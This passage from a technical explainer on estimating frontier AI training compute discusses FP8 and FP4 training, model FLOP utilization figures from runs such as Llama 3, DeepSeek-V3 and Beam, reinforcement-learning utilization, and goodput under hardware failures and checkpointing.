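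Several large FP8 runs are public. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with the first successful FP8 run of its kind, for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Meta used FP8 to pretrain Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 chips. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* mentions reports that Cohere also pretrained Command A in FP8. None of these models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose runs a forecaster is most likely to estimate. Rubin's design offers some indirect evidence about large customers in general, because Nvidia raised the FP8 speed far more than the BF16 speed, which would be odd if it expected them to keep training in BF16.

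The evidence for 4-bit pretraining is newer. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reported the first public 4-bit run on several trillion tokens, in which a model with 12 billion parameters closely tracked an FP8 version over 10 trillion tokens. Nvidia followed in June 2026 with a much larger model, which had 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The counting formula puts its training compute at 6.6e24 FLOP, a little under a third of the estimate for GPT-4. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) calls this run the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training that its authors know of. The run is still far smaller than those that gigawatt-scale sites make possible.

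To measure how much the 4-bit format reduced quality, Nvidia took copies of the model at three points in the run and continued training each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. Training became unstable at one stage, but switching to BF16 didn't fix this, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

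"4-bit training" still uses higher precision for some operations. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network's layers, and several other parts, in higher precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* that this was necessary even with their best method. When they put all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, it diverged after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short test can't show that a 4-bit method is safe for a frontier run.

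Some FP4 training methods don't do their arithmetic in 4 bits. The method in *Practical FP4 Training* runs on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and stores and sends some data in 4 bits, but does the heavy calculations in FP8. An FP4 peak speed would be wrong for such a run. *Practical FP4 Training* also mentions rumors that OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-120B in FP4, but notes that no public documentation confirms them.

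FP8 is the best default for a 2026 or 2027 run whose format is unknown. An estimator can include FP4 as a possibility for Blackwell and Rubin chips, but shouldn't assume it would double the result.

### Should an 8-bit operation count as much as a 16-bit one?

The usual total in FLOP counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. This makes GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on chips without FP8, comparable with a later FP8 model. Some forecasters also give a separate figure for FP8. Dean, for example, projects frontier runs in early 2027 of "2e28 FLOP (4e28 FLOP at fp8 precision)".

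The main argument for counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally is that 8-bit operations train a model almost as well. In tests at five model sizes, *Puro-2B* (2026) found that FP8 raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.004 compared with BF16. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports that 8-bit training matched BF16 for models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. If two developers trained the same model on the same data, one in BF16 and the other in an 8-bit format, they would get nearly the same result. Counting 8-bit operations at half weight would make the second developer appear to have used half as much compute.

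The argument against counting the gain from lower precision is that a developer can switch from BF16 to FP8 and do up to twice as many operations on the same Hopper or Blackwell chips, with no extra power. Anyone measuring how fast the industry's physical resources are growing should remove this gain, for example by weighting operations by bits, as TPP does. The gain is also hard to repeat, because after moving from 16 to 8 bits, developers can get another gain of up to 2x only by moving to 4 bits, and there is little room below that. A growth trend that includes the gain is therefore hard to sustain.

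Equal counting is less accurate for 4-bit operations because they reduce model quality more. In Agrusa and colleagues' runs of 1 trillion tokens, the final loss was about 0.8% higher than with BF16 for one model and 1.2% higher for another. Even small gaps matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If doubling the compute reduced the loss by 3%, a developer would need about 10% more compute to make up a gap of 0.4%, and about 30% more to make up 1.2%.

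It makes sense to count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally when estimating training compute, since the estimates are usually used to compare how much training models received. A total in 4-bit operations should come with a note of the format. Comparisons of chip capacity over time, however, need to use one format throughout.

### Matching utilization to the peak speed

Utilization is a fraction of a specific peak speed. **The peak speed used in the estimate must be the same one used to measure the utilization rate.** Otherwise, the estimate is off by a factor equal to the ratio between the two speeds.

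Llama 4 Behemoth shows how easily this can happen. Meta reported that the run achieved 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip. If the chips were H100s, this is 39% of the BF16 peak but 20% of the FP8 peak. The table applies both percentages to a hypothetical 100-day run on 32,000 H100s, with the single-run share and goodput both set to 1.

| Peak speed | Utilization | Training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
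| BF16, 0.99e15 FLOP/s | 39% of BF16 peak | 1.1e26 FLOP | correct |
| FP8, 1.98e15 FLOP/s | 20% of FP8 peak | 1.1e26 FLOP | correct |
| FP8, 1.98e15 FLOP/s | 39% of BF16 peak | 2.2e26 FLOP | twice too high |
| BF16, 0.99e15 FLOP/s | 20% of FP8 peak | 5.4e25 FLOP | twice too low |

The error in the third row is especially easy to make because 39% looks like a normal utilization rate and the run did use FP8. With Rubin, the same mistake would make the result 4.4 times too high.

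Utilization measured in one format doesn't carry over to another, since real speeds rise less than peak speeds. One reason is that part of the work stays in 16 bits. In *Puro-2B*, FP8 accelerated 72% of the computation. If everything ran at peak speed and FP8 doubled the speed of that 72%, the whole run would take 0.72 ÷ 2 + 0.28 = 0.64 of the original time, a speedup of 1.6. With Rubin's ratio of 4.4, the speedup would be about 2.2. The accelerated share is probably higher in larger models, but the run would get the full speedup only if that share reached 100%.

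Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports even smaller gains for a model with 8 billion parameters. On GB200 chips, training in FP8 was 1.33 times as fast as in BF16, and training in NVFP4 was 1.59 times as fast, although the peak speeds of these formats are two and four times that of BF16. Utilization, measured against each format's peak, fell from 47% in BF16 to 31% in FP8 and 19% in NVFP4. Going from FP8 to NVFP4 doubled the peak speed but made training only 20% faster, so an estimator who used the FP8 utilization for NVFP4 would have overstated the compute by a factor of 1.7.

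When a developer reports the speed it achieved per chip, as Meta did, the estimator can use that figure instead of multiplying peak speed by utilization, and doesn't need to choose a number format.

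## Setting the utilization rate

Chips in a training run spend much of their time moving data or waiting for each other, so they complete far fewer operations than their peak speed allows. For a finished run, the counting formula gives the operations that the training required, so model FLOP utilization (MFU) is:

**MFU = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) ÷ (chips × peak speed × time)**

Chips times time is chip-time, so a total in chip-hours is enough, even if the developer doesn't disclose the number of chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. The model has 37 billion active parameters:

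6 × 37e9 parameters × 1e12 tokens = 2.2e23 FLOP

180,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.99e15 FLOP/s = 6.4e23 FLOP

2.2e23 ÷ 6.4e23 ≈ 35%

This is 35% of the BF16 peak. DeepSeek trained in FP8, and the same speed is 17% of the FP8 peak.

The counting formula omits part of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for it that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B and sequences of 8,192 tokens, Nvidia counts 2.17e16 FLOP per sequence, 9% more than the formula gives. The gap is larger for longer texts, so two correctly calculated MFU figures for the same run can differ substantially just because one includes attention.

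### What keeps chips below their peak speed

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across many, which have to exchange results throughout each training step. In a mixture-of-experts model, every token's data also has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes how the time this takes depends on the hardware. Nvidia's engineers spread the experts of DeepSeek-V3 over groups of 64 chips. With H100s, each group covers eight servers, and the exchange between them would take nearly half of each step with the standard method. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips with fast links, so the whole group fits inside one rack.

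Developers try to hide the exchange by calculating at the same time, but this doesn't always work. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the exchange took about 15% of the chips' time. Hiding all of it would have made training up to 17% faster, but the actual gain was 1%, mostly because the calculations and the transfers slowed each other down.

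Memory bandwidth also limits utilization. One version of the H100 can do about 214 BF16 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). Any calculation that needs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle some of the time. Much of the work in training falls below that threshold, though multiplying large matrices doesn't. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the training time for Llama 3 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, and less than half for DeepSeek-V3, which has many small experts. On GB200s, the CPUs can also be too slow in issuing work to keep the GPUs busy.

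Many developers also arrange chips in a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The last group has nothing to do until the first batch of data reaches it, and the first group runs out of work before the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the idle fraction for a simple pipeline as:

idle fraction = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages + batches − 1)

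With 16 pipeline stages, the chips would be idle 48% of the time if each step had 16 small batches, and 32% of the time if it had 32. Better schedules reduce this a lot, but the number of batches still matters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that MFU fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips. Meta kept the total number of tokens per step constant, so each pipeline had half as much data to process. A developer that spreads a run over hundreds of thousands of chips will face the same problem unless it can also use many more tokens per step.

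In mixture-of-experts models, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips holding experts that receive fewer tokens have to wait for the rest. Benchmarks often avoid this by distributing tokens evenly or at random, so they slightly overstate training speed. When Tao and colleagues used the model's own routing instead, training was about 1% slower for their smallest model and 9% slower for a larger one whose experts were on different chips.

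Finally, chips may do some calculations twice. Working backward through the model requires intermediate results from running it forward. If these don't fit in memory, the chips discard some and recalculate them later. This recomputation keeps the hardware busy but isn't part of the operations the model requires, so MFU excludes it. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every layer reduced throughput by 21%.

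Some developers publish hardware FLOP utilization, which, unlike MFU, includes recomputation. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144 Google TPU v4 chips with 57.8% hardware utilization and 46.2% MFU. Mistaking the higher figure for MFU would overstate the training compute by 25%.

### Measured rates

The best evidence comes from completed runs, but few developers disclose enough. Among recent runs on Blackwell chips, the most detailed account is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion active. Reflection pretrained it in BF16 on 6,144 GB300s. MFU was 21% when training ran steadily but averaged 18% because the system took most of an hour to regain full speed after each restart. Reflection calculated these rates using a peak speed of 2.25e15 FLOP/s. Using the 2.5e15 given in the previous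 section lowers them to 19% and 16%.

Benchmarks are more common. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives results for up to 2,304 H100s. Nvidia's engineers publish speeds for H100s, GB200s and GB300s, and the table gives these as percentages of the peak speeds in the previous section. The percentages for Tao and colleagues' tests on B300s are based on their own peak of 2.25e15 FLOP/s. Where training used FP8, the table gives the same speed as a percentage of each of the two peaks.

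| Model | Chips | Format | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed runs** | | | | |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | BF16 | 38–43% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | FP8 | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000, probably H100s | FP8 | 39% | 20% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | BF16 | 16–19% | |
| **Benchmarks** | | | | |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 H100s | BF16 | 54% | |
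| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 H100s | FP8 | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 37% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200s | BF16 | 34% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200s | FP8 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300s | FP8 | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100s | BF16 | 32% | |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200s | BF16 | 30% | |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200s | FP8 | 37% | 18% |
| Six Olmo-core test models | 16 to 512 B300s | BF16 | 34–40% | |
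| Olmo-core test model, 1.2 trillion parameters | 512 B300s | FP8 | 38% | 19% |

The highest utilization rates are for Llama 3 405B, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model. A forecaster who expects a frontier model to use mixture-of-experts should give these rates less weight.

Benchmarks also tend to show higher utilization than real runs because they are short, use fewer chips and usually reflect the best settings the engineers found. Tao and colleagues, for instance, report the highest speed they observed for each model. The Llama 3 benchmark reached 54%, compared with 41% for Meta's own run on 16,384 chips, although part of that difference comes from later software. Patel and Nishball found that software improvements alone raised MFU from 34% to 54% during 2024 for a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s. Runs on a new generation of chips may therefore start with low utilization. In August 2025,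 months after the first GB200 racks arrived, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on them.

Improvements of that size haven't lasted from one chip generation to the next. Epoch AI's trend across 22 models was only about 1.1x per year, so a forecaster shouldn't extend 2024's gains to 2027.

The rates for DeepSeek-V3 also depend on how Nvidia counts operations. Dividing Nvidia's reported speed per chip by the tokens each chip processed per second gives 2.6e11 FLOP per token, 17% more than six times the active parameters. The extra operations probably come from attention and from a part of the model that predicts additional tokens. Using six times the active parameters instead lowers the GB200 result in FP8 from 42% to 36% of the BF16 peak. For Qwen3-235B on GB300s, Nvidia's count per token is five times as high with texts of 131,072 tokens as with texts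 of 4,096.

Reflection's count, by contrast, omits most of the attention computation. This made little difference in Beam's main pretraining, where attention was about 2% of the total. But Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection later trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000 tokens. Some of that fall must come from operations Reflection didn't count.

Beam's low utilization during the main stage of pretraining is harder to explain. The model uses under 5% of its parameters for each token, which makes high utilization difficult, but Tao and colleagues reached 38% with a test model about as sparse. Beam was Reflection's first open model, and a more experienced developer would probably have done better. But developers with poor utilization have little reason to publish it, so the other completed runs may have had above-average utilization.

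### Rates recovered from chip-hours

An MFU figure in a technical report usually describes the speed while training is running. The total chip-hours give a realized rate, which also reflects whatever went wrong. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model card reproduced on Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page gives 30.84 million H100-hours, and a page of technical notes titled *Llama 3.1* gives 15.6 trillion training tokens:

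6 × 405e9 parameters × 15.6e12 tokens = 3.8e25 FLOP

30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.99e15 FLOP/s = 1.1e26 FLOP

3.8e25 ÷ 1.1e26 ≈ 34.5%

The realized rate is well below the 38% to 43% MFU that Meta reported. Lost time explains part of the gap, since Meta put its effective training time at just over 90%. If Meta's MFU includes attention, that explains most of the rest. Erben and colleagues' detailed count of 4.06e25 FLOP would raise the realized rate to 37%, which matches a 41% MFU multiplied by 0.9 to account for lost time. Chip-hours can also include work that the token count leaves out, such as post-training or abandoned attempts.

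DeepSeek-V3's realized rate is 34.6% of the BF16 peak, calculated from 2.664 million H800-hours and 14.8 trillion tokens. The two models' rates are so close partly by coincidence, because Meta trained in BF16 and DeepSeek in FP8. DeepSeek's figure may also be less complete, because its total is exactly 180,000 hours per trillion tokens. The company may have multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours it used, in which case the 34.6% would not account for interruptions.

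Beam's realized rate is much lower. Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, which works out to 12.8% utilization with Reflection's peak speed and 11.5% with a peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s. Multiplying the average MFU of 18% by the 77% of the time that Reflection counts as productive gives 13.9%, slightly above both estimates from chip-hours.

Because realized rates include lost time, they go with a goodput of 1.

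### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Generating the responses is part of the run, so those operations count toward training compute, but chip utilization is low during this step.

Memory traffic limits utilization when a model generates text. The chip has to read all the active parameters from memory for each token, and the model generates one token at a time. In BF16, each parameter takes two bytes and is used in two operations, so a chip generating a single response does about one operation per byte read. It needs about 214 to reach full speed, so it runs at roughly 0.5% of its peak. Generating many responses together lets them share each read of the parameters, but each response also needs its own stored data about the preceding text, which takes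 up memory and must be reread for every token.

Responses also vary in length, so chips with short responses sit idle if training waits for all of them to finish. In *RollPacker* (2025), which tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s, writing responses took about 70% of each step and training took 21% to 23%. *TAILROLL* (2026) puts writing at 50% to 76% of the step, during which the chips were idle 17% to 57% of the time. In one workload studied in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), about half of chip-time went to waiting for the slowest worker. In *TIDE* (2026), the loss from idle and inefficient chips was smaller, at 17% to 40% of the chip-hours in each step.

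Large developers can avoid much of this waiting by using some chips to generate text while others train the model. Reflection did this for Beam, but still needed 3.9 to 5.4 generation chips for each training chip.

None of these sources gives the MFU of a whole reinforcement learning run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) had to assume a rate to convert training compute to cost. The main text gives 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10% as the 10th and 90th percentiles in their simulation. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 10% and 3.2%, so choosing one range over the other changes the result by a factor of about three. Denain and Wu don't explain the difference or provide measurements for either range.

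A rough calculation can help choose between them. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6. If a developer trains once on every token the model writes, the total is 8, or a third more than the training alone. So:

**MFU in reinforcement learning ≈ share of chip-time spent training × MFU while training × 8/6**

In the *RollPacker* tests, training took about 22% of the time. If the chips reached 35% of their BF16 peak while training, the average over the whole step was 0.22 × 0.35 × 8/6, or about 10%. For Beam, only 16% to 20% of the chips were training. If their MFU was between the 7.7% and 13.7% that Reflection measured in pretraining on long texts, the average was about 2% to 4%. Discarded responses and any time the training chips spent waiting would change the result. The calculation favors the range in the appendix, and an estimator could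 reasonably use 2% to 10% of the BF16 peak, with 5% as a central value.

### Averaging over a whole run

Reinforcement learning used to be too small a part of training for this to matter. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, including reinforcement learning, took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. Beam's reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks, or about 294,000 chip-days. The main stage of pretraining took 135,000 chip-days, so reinforcement learning made up over two-thirds of the combined total.

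The average MFU of a run depends on how much chip-time each stage takes. If pretraining has an MFU of 35%, reinforcement learning has 5%, and each takes half the chip-time, the average is:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 20%

An estimator who applied 35% to the whole run would overstate its compute by a factor of 1.75.

The weights must be shares of chip-time, not of operations. In this example, reinforcement learning takes half the chip-time but contributes an eighth of the operations. If it contributed half the operations, it would need 87.5% of the chip-time, and average utilization would fall below 9%.

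Average utilization is more sensitive to the share of reinforcement learning than to its MFU. With equal shares, raising the MFU of reinforcement learning from 1% to 20%, the full span of Denain and Wu's two ranges, raises the average from 18% to 27.5%. Keeping that MFU at 5% and increasing the share of reinforcement learning from 20% to 70% lowers the average from 29% to 14%. Developers rarely publish this share, so estimating it is a better use of time than refining the utilization of either stage.

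### The range to use

The ranges in the table below are judgments based on these measurements, meant to cover about 80% of the possibilities for a frontier run on H100 or Blackwell chips. They exclude time lost to failures, which goodput accounts for.

| Part of the run | Share of BF16 peak | Central value | Share of FP8 peak | Central value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 20–45% | 30% | 10–22% | 15% | 2.3 |
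| Whole run, including reinforcement learning | 12–35% | 20% | 6–17% | 10% | 2.9 |

The pretraining range runs from just above Beam's rate to a little above Meta's best result for Llama 3. Denain and Wu assumed less, 15% to 35%, because the H800s in their analysis have slower links and memory than H100s. But DeepSeek-V3's training on H800s reached the top of their range.

The bottom of the range for the whole run assumes an MFU of 25% in pretraining and 2% in reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning taking 55% of the chip-time. The top assumes 40% and 10%, with reinforcement learning taking 17%. If an estimator knows roughly how the developer divides its chips between the two stages, calculating each stage separately is better.

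These ranges are less reliable for the largest sites and the newest chips. The largest measured run used 32,000 chips, while a gigawatt of IT power can run about 480,000 GB200s. For Rubin, whose FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak, the two sets of percentages give speeds that differ by a factor of 2.2, and the true speed is probably between them.

Forecasters typically assume a utilization rate of 30%, 35% or 40%. Dean's projections use 40%, and Epoch AI uses 30% in an example estimate of a past model's compute. All three values are reasonable for pretraining as shares of the BF16 peak, and the choice among them changes the result by a factor of 1.3 at most. For a run that spends half its chip-time on reinforcement learning, these values are 1.5 to 2 times the central value of 20%. Multiplying them by the FP8 peak instead of the BF16 peak would double the error, to a factor of 3 to 4.

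## Allowing for failures and restarts

Goodput, the last factor in the formula, accounts for stopped time and repeated work, which the utilization ranges in the previous section leave out.

In standard training, thousands of chips combine their results at the end of each step, and none can continue until all have finished. A step took about 20 seconds in a Meta test on 98,000 chips. If one chip fails, the others wait for results that never arrive. The communication software usually needs a fixed list of participants, so it can't leave the failed chip out. The developer has to stop the job, replace the faulty machine if necessary, and restart every chip from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

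Failures and restarts take up time in four ways. The figures in the table come from a ByteDance paper, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and from papers by two Meta teams, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) and *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024).

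| Loss | What happens | Reported times |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or engineers notice the failure and find the faulty machine | About 1 minute to notice a clear error and 2 to 15 minutes to find its source |
| Restart | The job gets new machines, reconnects the chips and loads the checkpoint | 8 to 13 minutes for 2,048 to 16,384 chips at ByteDance, up to 10 minutes for 98,000 at Meta |
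| Repeated work | The chips redo the steps since the last checkpoint | Half the interval between checkpoints, on average |
| Saving | Training pauses while the chips write a checkpoint | 0.02 to 13 seconds in ByteDance's tests on 16,384 chips, about 5 minutes on Meta's A100 clusters |

Some failures take much longer to find. More than 10% of the incidents at ByteDance gave no clear error message. A job that hangs may produce no output until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes, and engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one such case. Chips can also return wrong answers without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the chips responsible.

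### How often to save

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. About 78% were due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta also interrupted the run 47 times for planned work such as firmware upgrades. Even so, effective training time was above 90%, and the failures required significant manual intervention only three times.

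54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions

Saving more often reduces the work that a failure destroys, but it also means more pauses. If each save stops training for a time *w*, the interval between saves is *T*, and the mean time between interruptions is *M*, the two losses together take up this fraction of the time:

*w* ÷ *T* + *T* ÷ 2*M*

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard approximation, named after Young and Daly:

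**best interval = √(2 × saving time × mean time between interruptions)**

Suppose saving a checkpoint takes 10 seconds. With 3.1 hours (11,140 seconds) between interruptions, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 10 × 11,140) ≈ 472 seconds, or about 8 minutes. Saving and repeated work each take up about 2.1% of the time. If detection and restart take 10 minutes in total, they use another 5.4%, so goodput is about 90%. If saving took one minute instead, the best interval would be 19 minutes and goodput would fall to about 84%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that Meta could only exceed 90% by keeping both saves and restarts short.

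Kokolis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a hypothetical run on 12,000 A100s in one of Meta's research clusters. To reach 90%, Meta would have to cut the time per save to about 10 seconds or reduce the failure rate from 6.5 to about 1 per thousand server-days.

### Scaling the failure rate to a gigawatt site

If each chip is equally likely to cause an interruption, the time between interruptions is inversely proportional to the number of chips. Kokolis and colleagues found that this held for jobs of 32 to 4,096 chips. A gigawatt of facility power can run about 370,000 GB200-generation chips, 22.6 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, interruptions would come every 8.2 minutes on average.

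Failure rates vary, however, so the table applies the same scaling to other clusters.

| Evidence | Chip-years per interruption | Interval with 370,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 5.8 | 8 minutes |
| Later Meta run, about 32,000 chips | 9.5 | 14 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 chips | 3.4 | 5 minutes |
| Meta research cluster, 16,000 A100s | 3.4 | 5 minutes |
| Meta research cluster, 8,000 A100s | 9.4 | 13 minutes |

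The failure rate also changes over time. In the larger research cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year, as engineers fixed some problems and others appeared. New equipment tends to fail more often. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators where frequent failures interrupted jobs until the operators began testing machines before assigning them work.

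The old stop-and-restart design would work badly with 370,000 chips. A 10-minute restart would be longer than the average time between interruptions, so another failure would often occur before training resumed. If failures are random and a failure during a restart means starting the restart over, goodput can't exceed e^(−restart time ÷ time between interruptions), even if saving takes no time. Here that is e^(−10 ÷ 8.2), or about 30%. The 370,000 chips would make no more progress than about 110,000 chips that never failed. A developer using this design would gain nothing by going beyond about 300,000 chips, because the extra failures would cancel out the extra speed.

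Even this is optimistic, because restarts take longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting 16,000 chips took 17 seconds and reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds.

### Keeping the run going

Developers can shorten restarts by keeping spare machines ready. ByteDance prepares enough to cover 99% of cases, which is four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. In its tests, this made recovery about 11 times as fast as restarting the whole job with newly assigned machines. Many failures don't require a spare. *Leto* (2026) cites a ByteDance study of 19 large jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study on 256 chips in which it resolved 73%.

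Google builds spare capacity into its clusters. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a pod of 9,216 chips in racks of 64. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and have 16 racks, or 11% of the pod, left over as spares. Optical switches can connect any of these in place of a failed rack. An estimator who starts from the number of installed chips should exclude idle spares through the single-run share, not through goodput.

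In-memory checkpoints reduce the time spent saving and repeating work. Each machine copies its state into its own memory and that of another machine while training continues, rather than writing to distant storage. ByteDance's system can save after every step and still train at more than 99% of normal speed, so a failure loses little more than one step of work. *Gemini* (2023) describes a similar method, in which Google recovered directly from an intact copy of the model in memory.

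Faster restarts still leave every chip idle after each failure. The largest gains come from letting the rest of the cluster continue training. Meta divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, the other 11 groups pause briefly and then continue, while the failed group restarts, copies the current state from a healthy group and rejoins. In smaller tests on 256 chips, temporarily losing groups did not significantly affect the model's final quality.

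Meta calculates that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, assuming a failure every 18 minutes. After each failure, the old design stops all the chips for 10 minutes, while the new one stops them for 3 and runs 11 of the 12 groups for another 7. But Meta tested the system at full scale only once, briefly, and the 3-minute figure seems to rely on fixes it hadn't yet confirmed. In the test, training paused for about 3 minutes when a group failed and another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Using those times in Meta's calculation gives 72%.

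The assumed failure rate matters just as much. Meta's earlier run on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 50 minutes, and the old design would reach 80% and the new one 93%. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two rates. A cluster spread over several buildings may fail more often per chip.

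For any design of this kind, goodput is roughly:

**(1 − pause per failure ÷ time between interruptions) × (1 − share of chips missing)**

A cluster of 370,000 chips would have about 45 groups of 8,192. If interruptions came every 8.2 minutes and a group took 10 minutes to recover, 2.7% of the chips would be missing on average. Goodput would be about 62% if each interruption paused training for 3 minutes, 85% for 1 minute and 91% for 30 seconds, so the length of the pause matters far more than the missing chips.

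According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system pauses for tens of seconds to drop a failed group of chips, compared with 10 minutes or more for the older method. It then runs at about 97% of full speed until the group returns.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, goes further by letting each group train its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program regularly merges the copies from whichever groups are available. In a simulation of 150,000 chips, goodput was 72% if every failure stopped the whole run, 88% if the run could drop failed chips, and 99% with 16 independent groups. The team assumed one interruption per chip-year, nearly six times the Llama 3 rate, or one every 3.5 minutes across the simulated cluster. At any of the rates in the table above, interruptions would be less frequent than that even with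 370,000 chips. The simulation also assumed that the system could reconfigure itself in tens of seconds, so its results don't apply to developers with slower software.

### Goodput in real runs

| Run | Chips | Goodput | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | TPU v4s, number not given | 97% | measured |
| ByteDance, 70-billion-parameter class | 9,600 Nvidia Hopper chips | up to 97% | measured over three months |
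| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | over 90% | measured |
| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | 95–97% | measured |
| Gemini 2.5 | several pods of 8,960 TPU v5ps | 89–93% | measured |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 77% | measured |
| Meta's fault-tolerant design | 98,000 H100s | 72–80% | calculated from one test |

The two figures for Gemini 2.5 reflect different definitions. Google's chips were computing 93.4% of the time, which Jouppi and colleagues call a goodput of 93%. But about 4.5% of the steps were either repeats or work that Google discarded while fixing problems with the model. Excluding those steps leaves 0.934 × 0.955, or about 89%, which more closely matches the definition used here. Other developers' figures may also count some discarded work as productive.

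ByteDance's goodput was lower for a mixture-of-experts model than for the model in the table, because engineers changed the software more often and sometimes had to undo the changes. Code and data changes accounted for 17% of all the incidents ByteDance recorded in three months, so better hardware alone won't bring goodput to 100%.

Evidence from the newest rack-scale systems is limited. Kokolis and colleagues expected that with the GB200, operators would have to repair a whole rack instead of a single server, which makes it more valuable to keep running despite a fault. Beam's 77% is the only figure in the table for such a system, and it may partly reflect Reflection's inexperience. Some of the trouble was in software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a bug that kept network card failures from showing up as errors, so jobs hung.

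Reinforcement learning may tolerate failures better than pretraining. Most of Beam's chips were generating text at that stage, and when one of these failed, the system could move its work to a healthy machine. Only failures among the training chips forced a restart. Reflection's software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures automatically, although this count doesn't measure the time lost.

### Avoiding a double deduction

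The right goodput depends on how much lost time the utilization rate already includes.

| Basis of the utilization rate | Example | Goodput to use |
|---|---|---|
| Speed during steady training, or in a benchmark | 38–43% for Llama 3 | the full allowance |
| Average speed while the job was running, including slow periods after restarts | 18% for Beam | an allowance for stopped time and repeated work only |
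| Useful operations divided by the peak capacity of all the chip-time in the run | 34.5% for Llama 3 | 1 |

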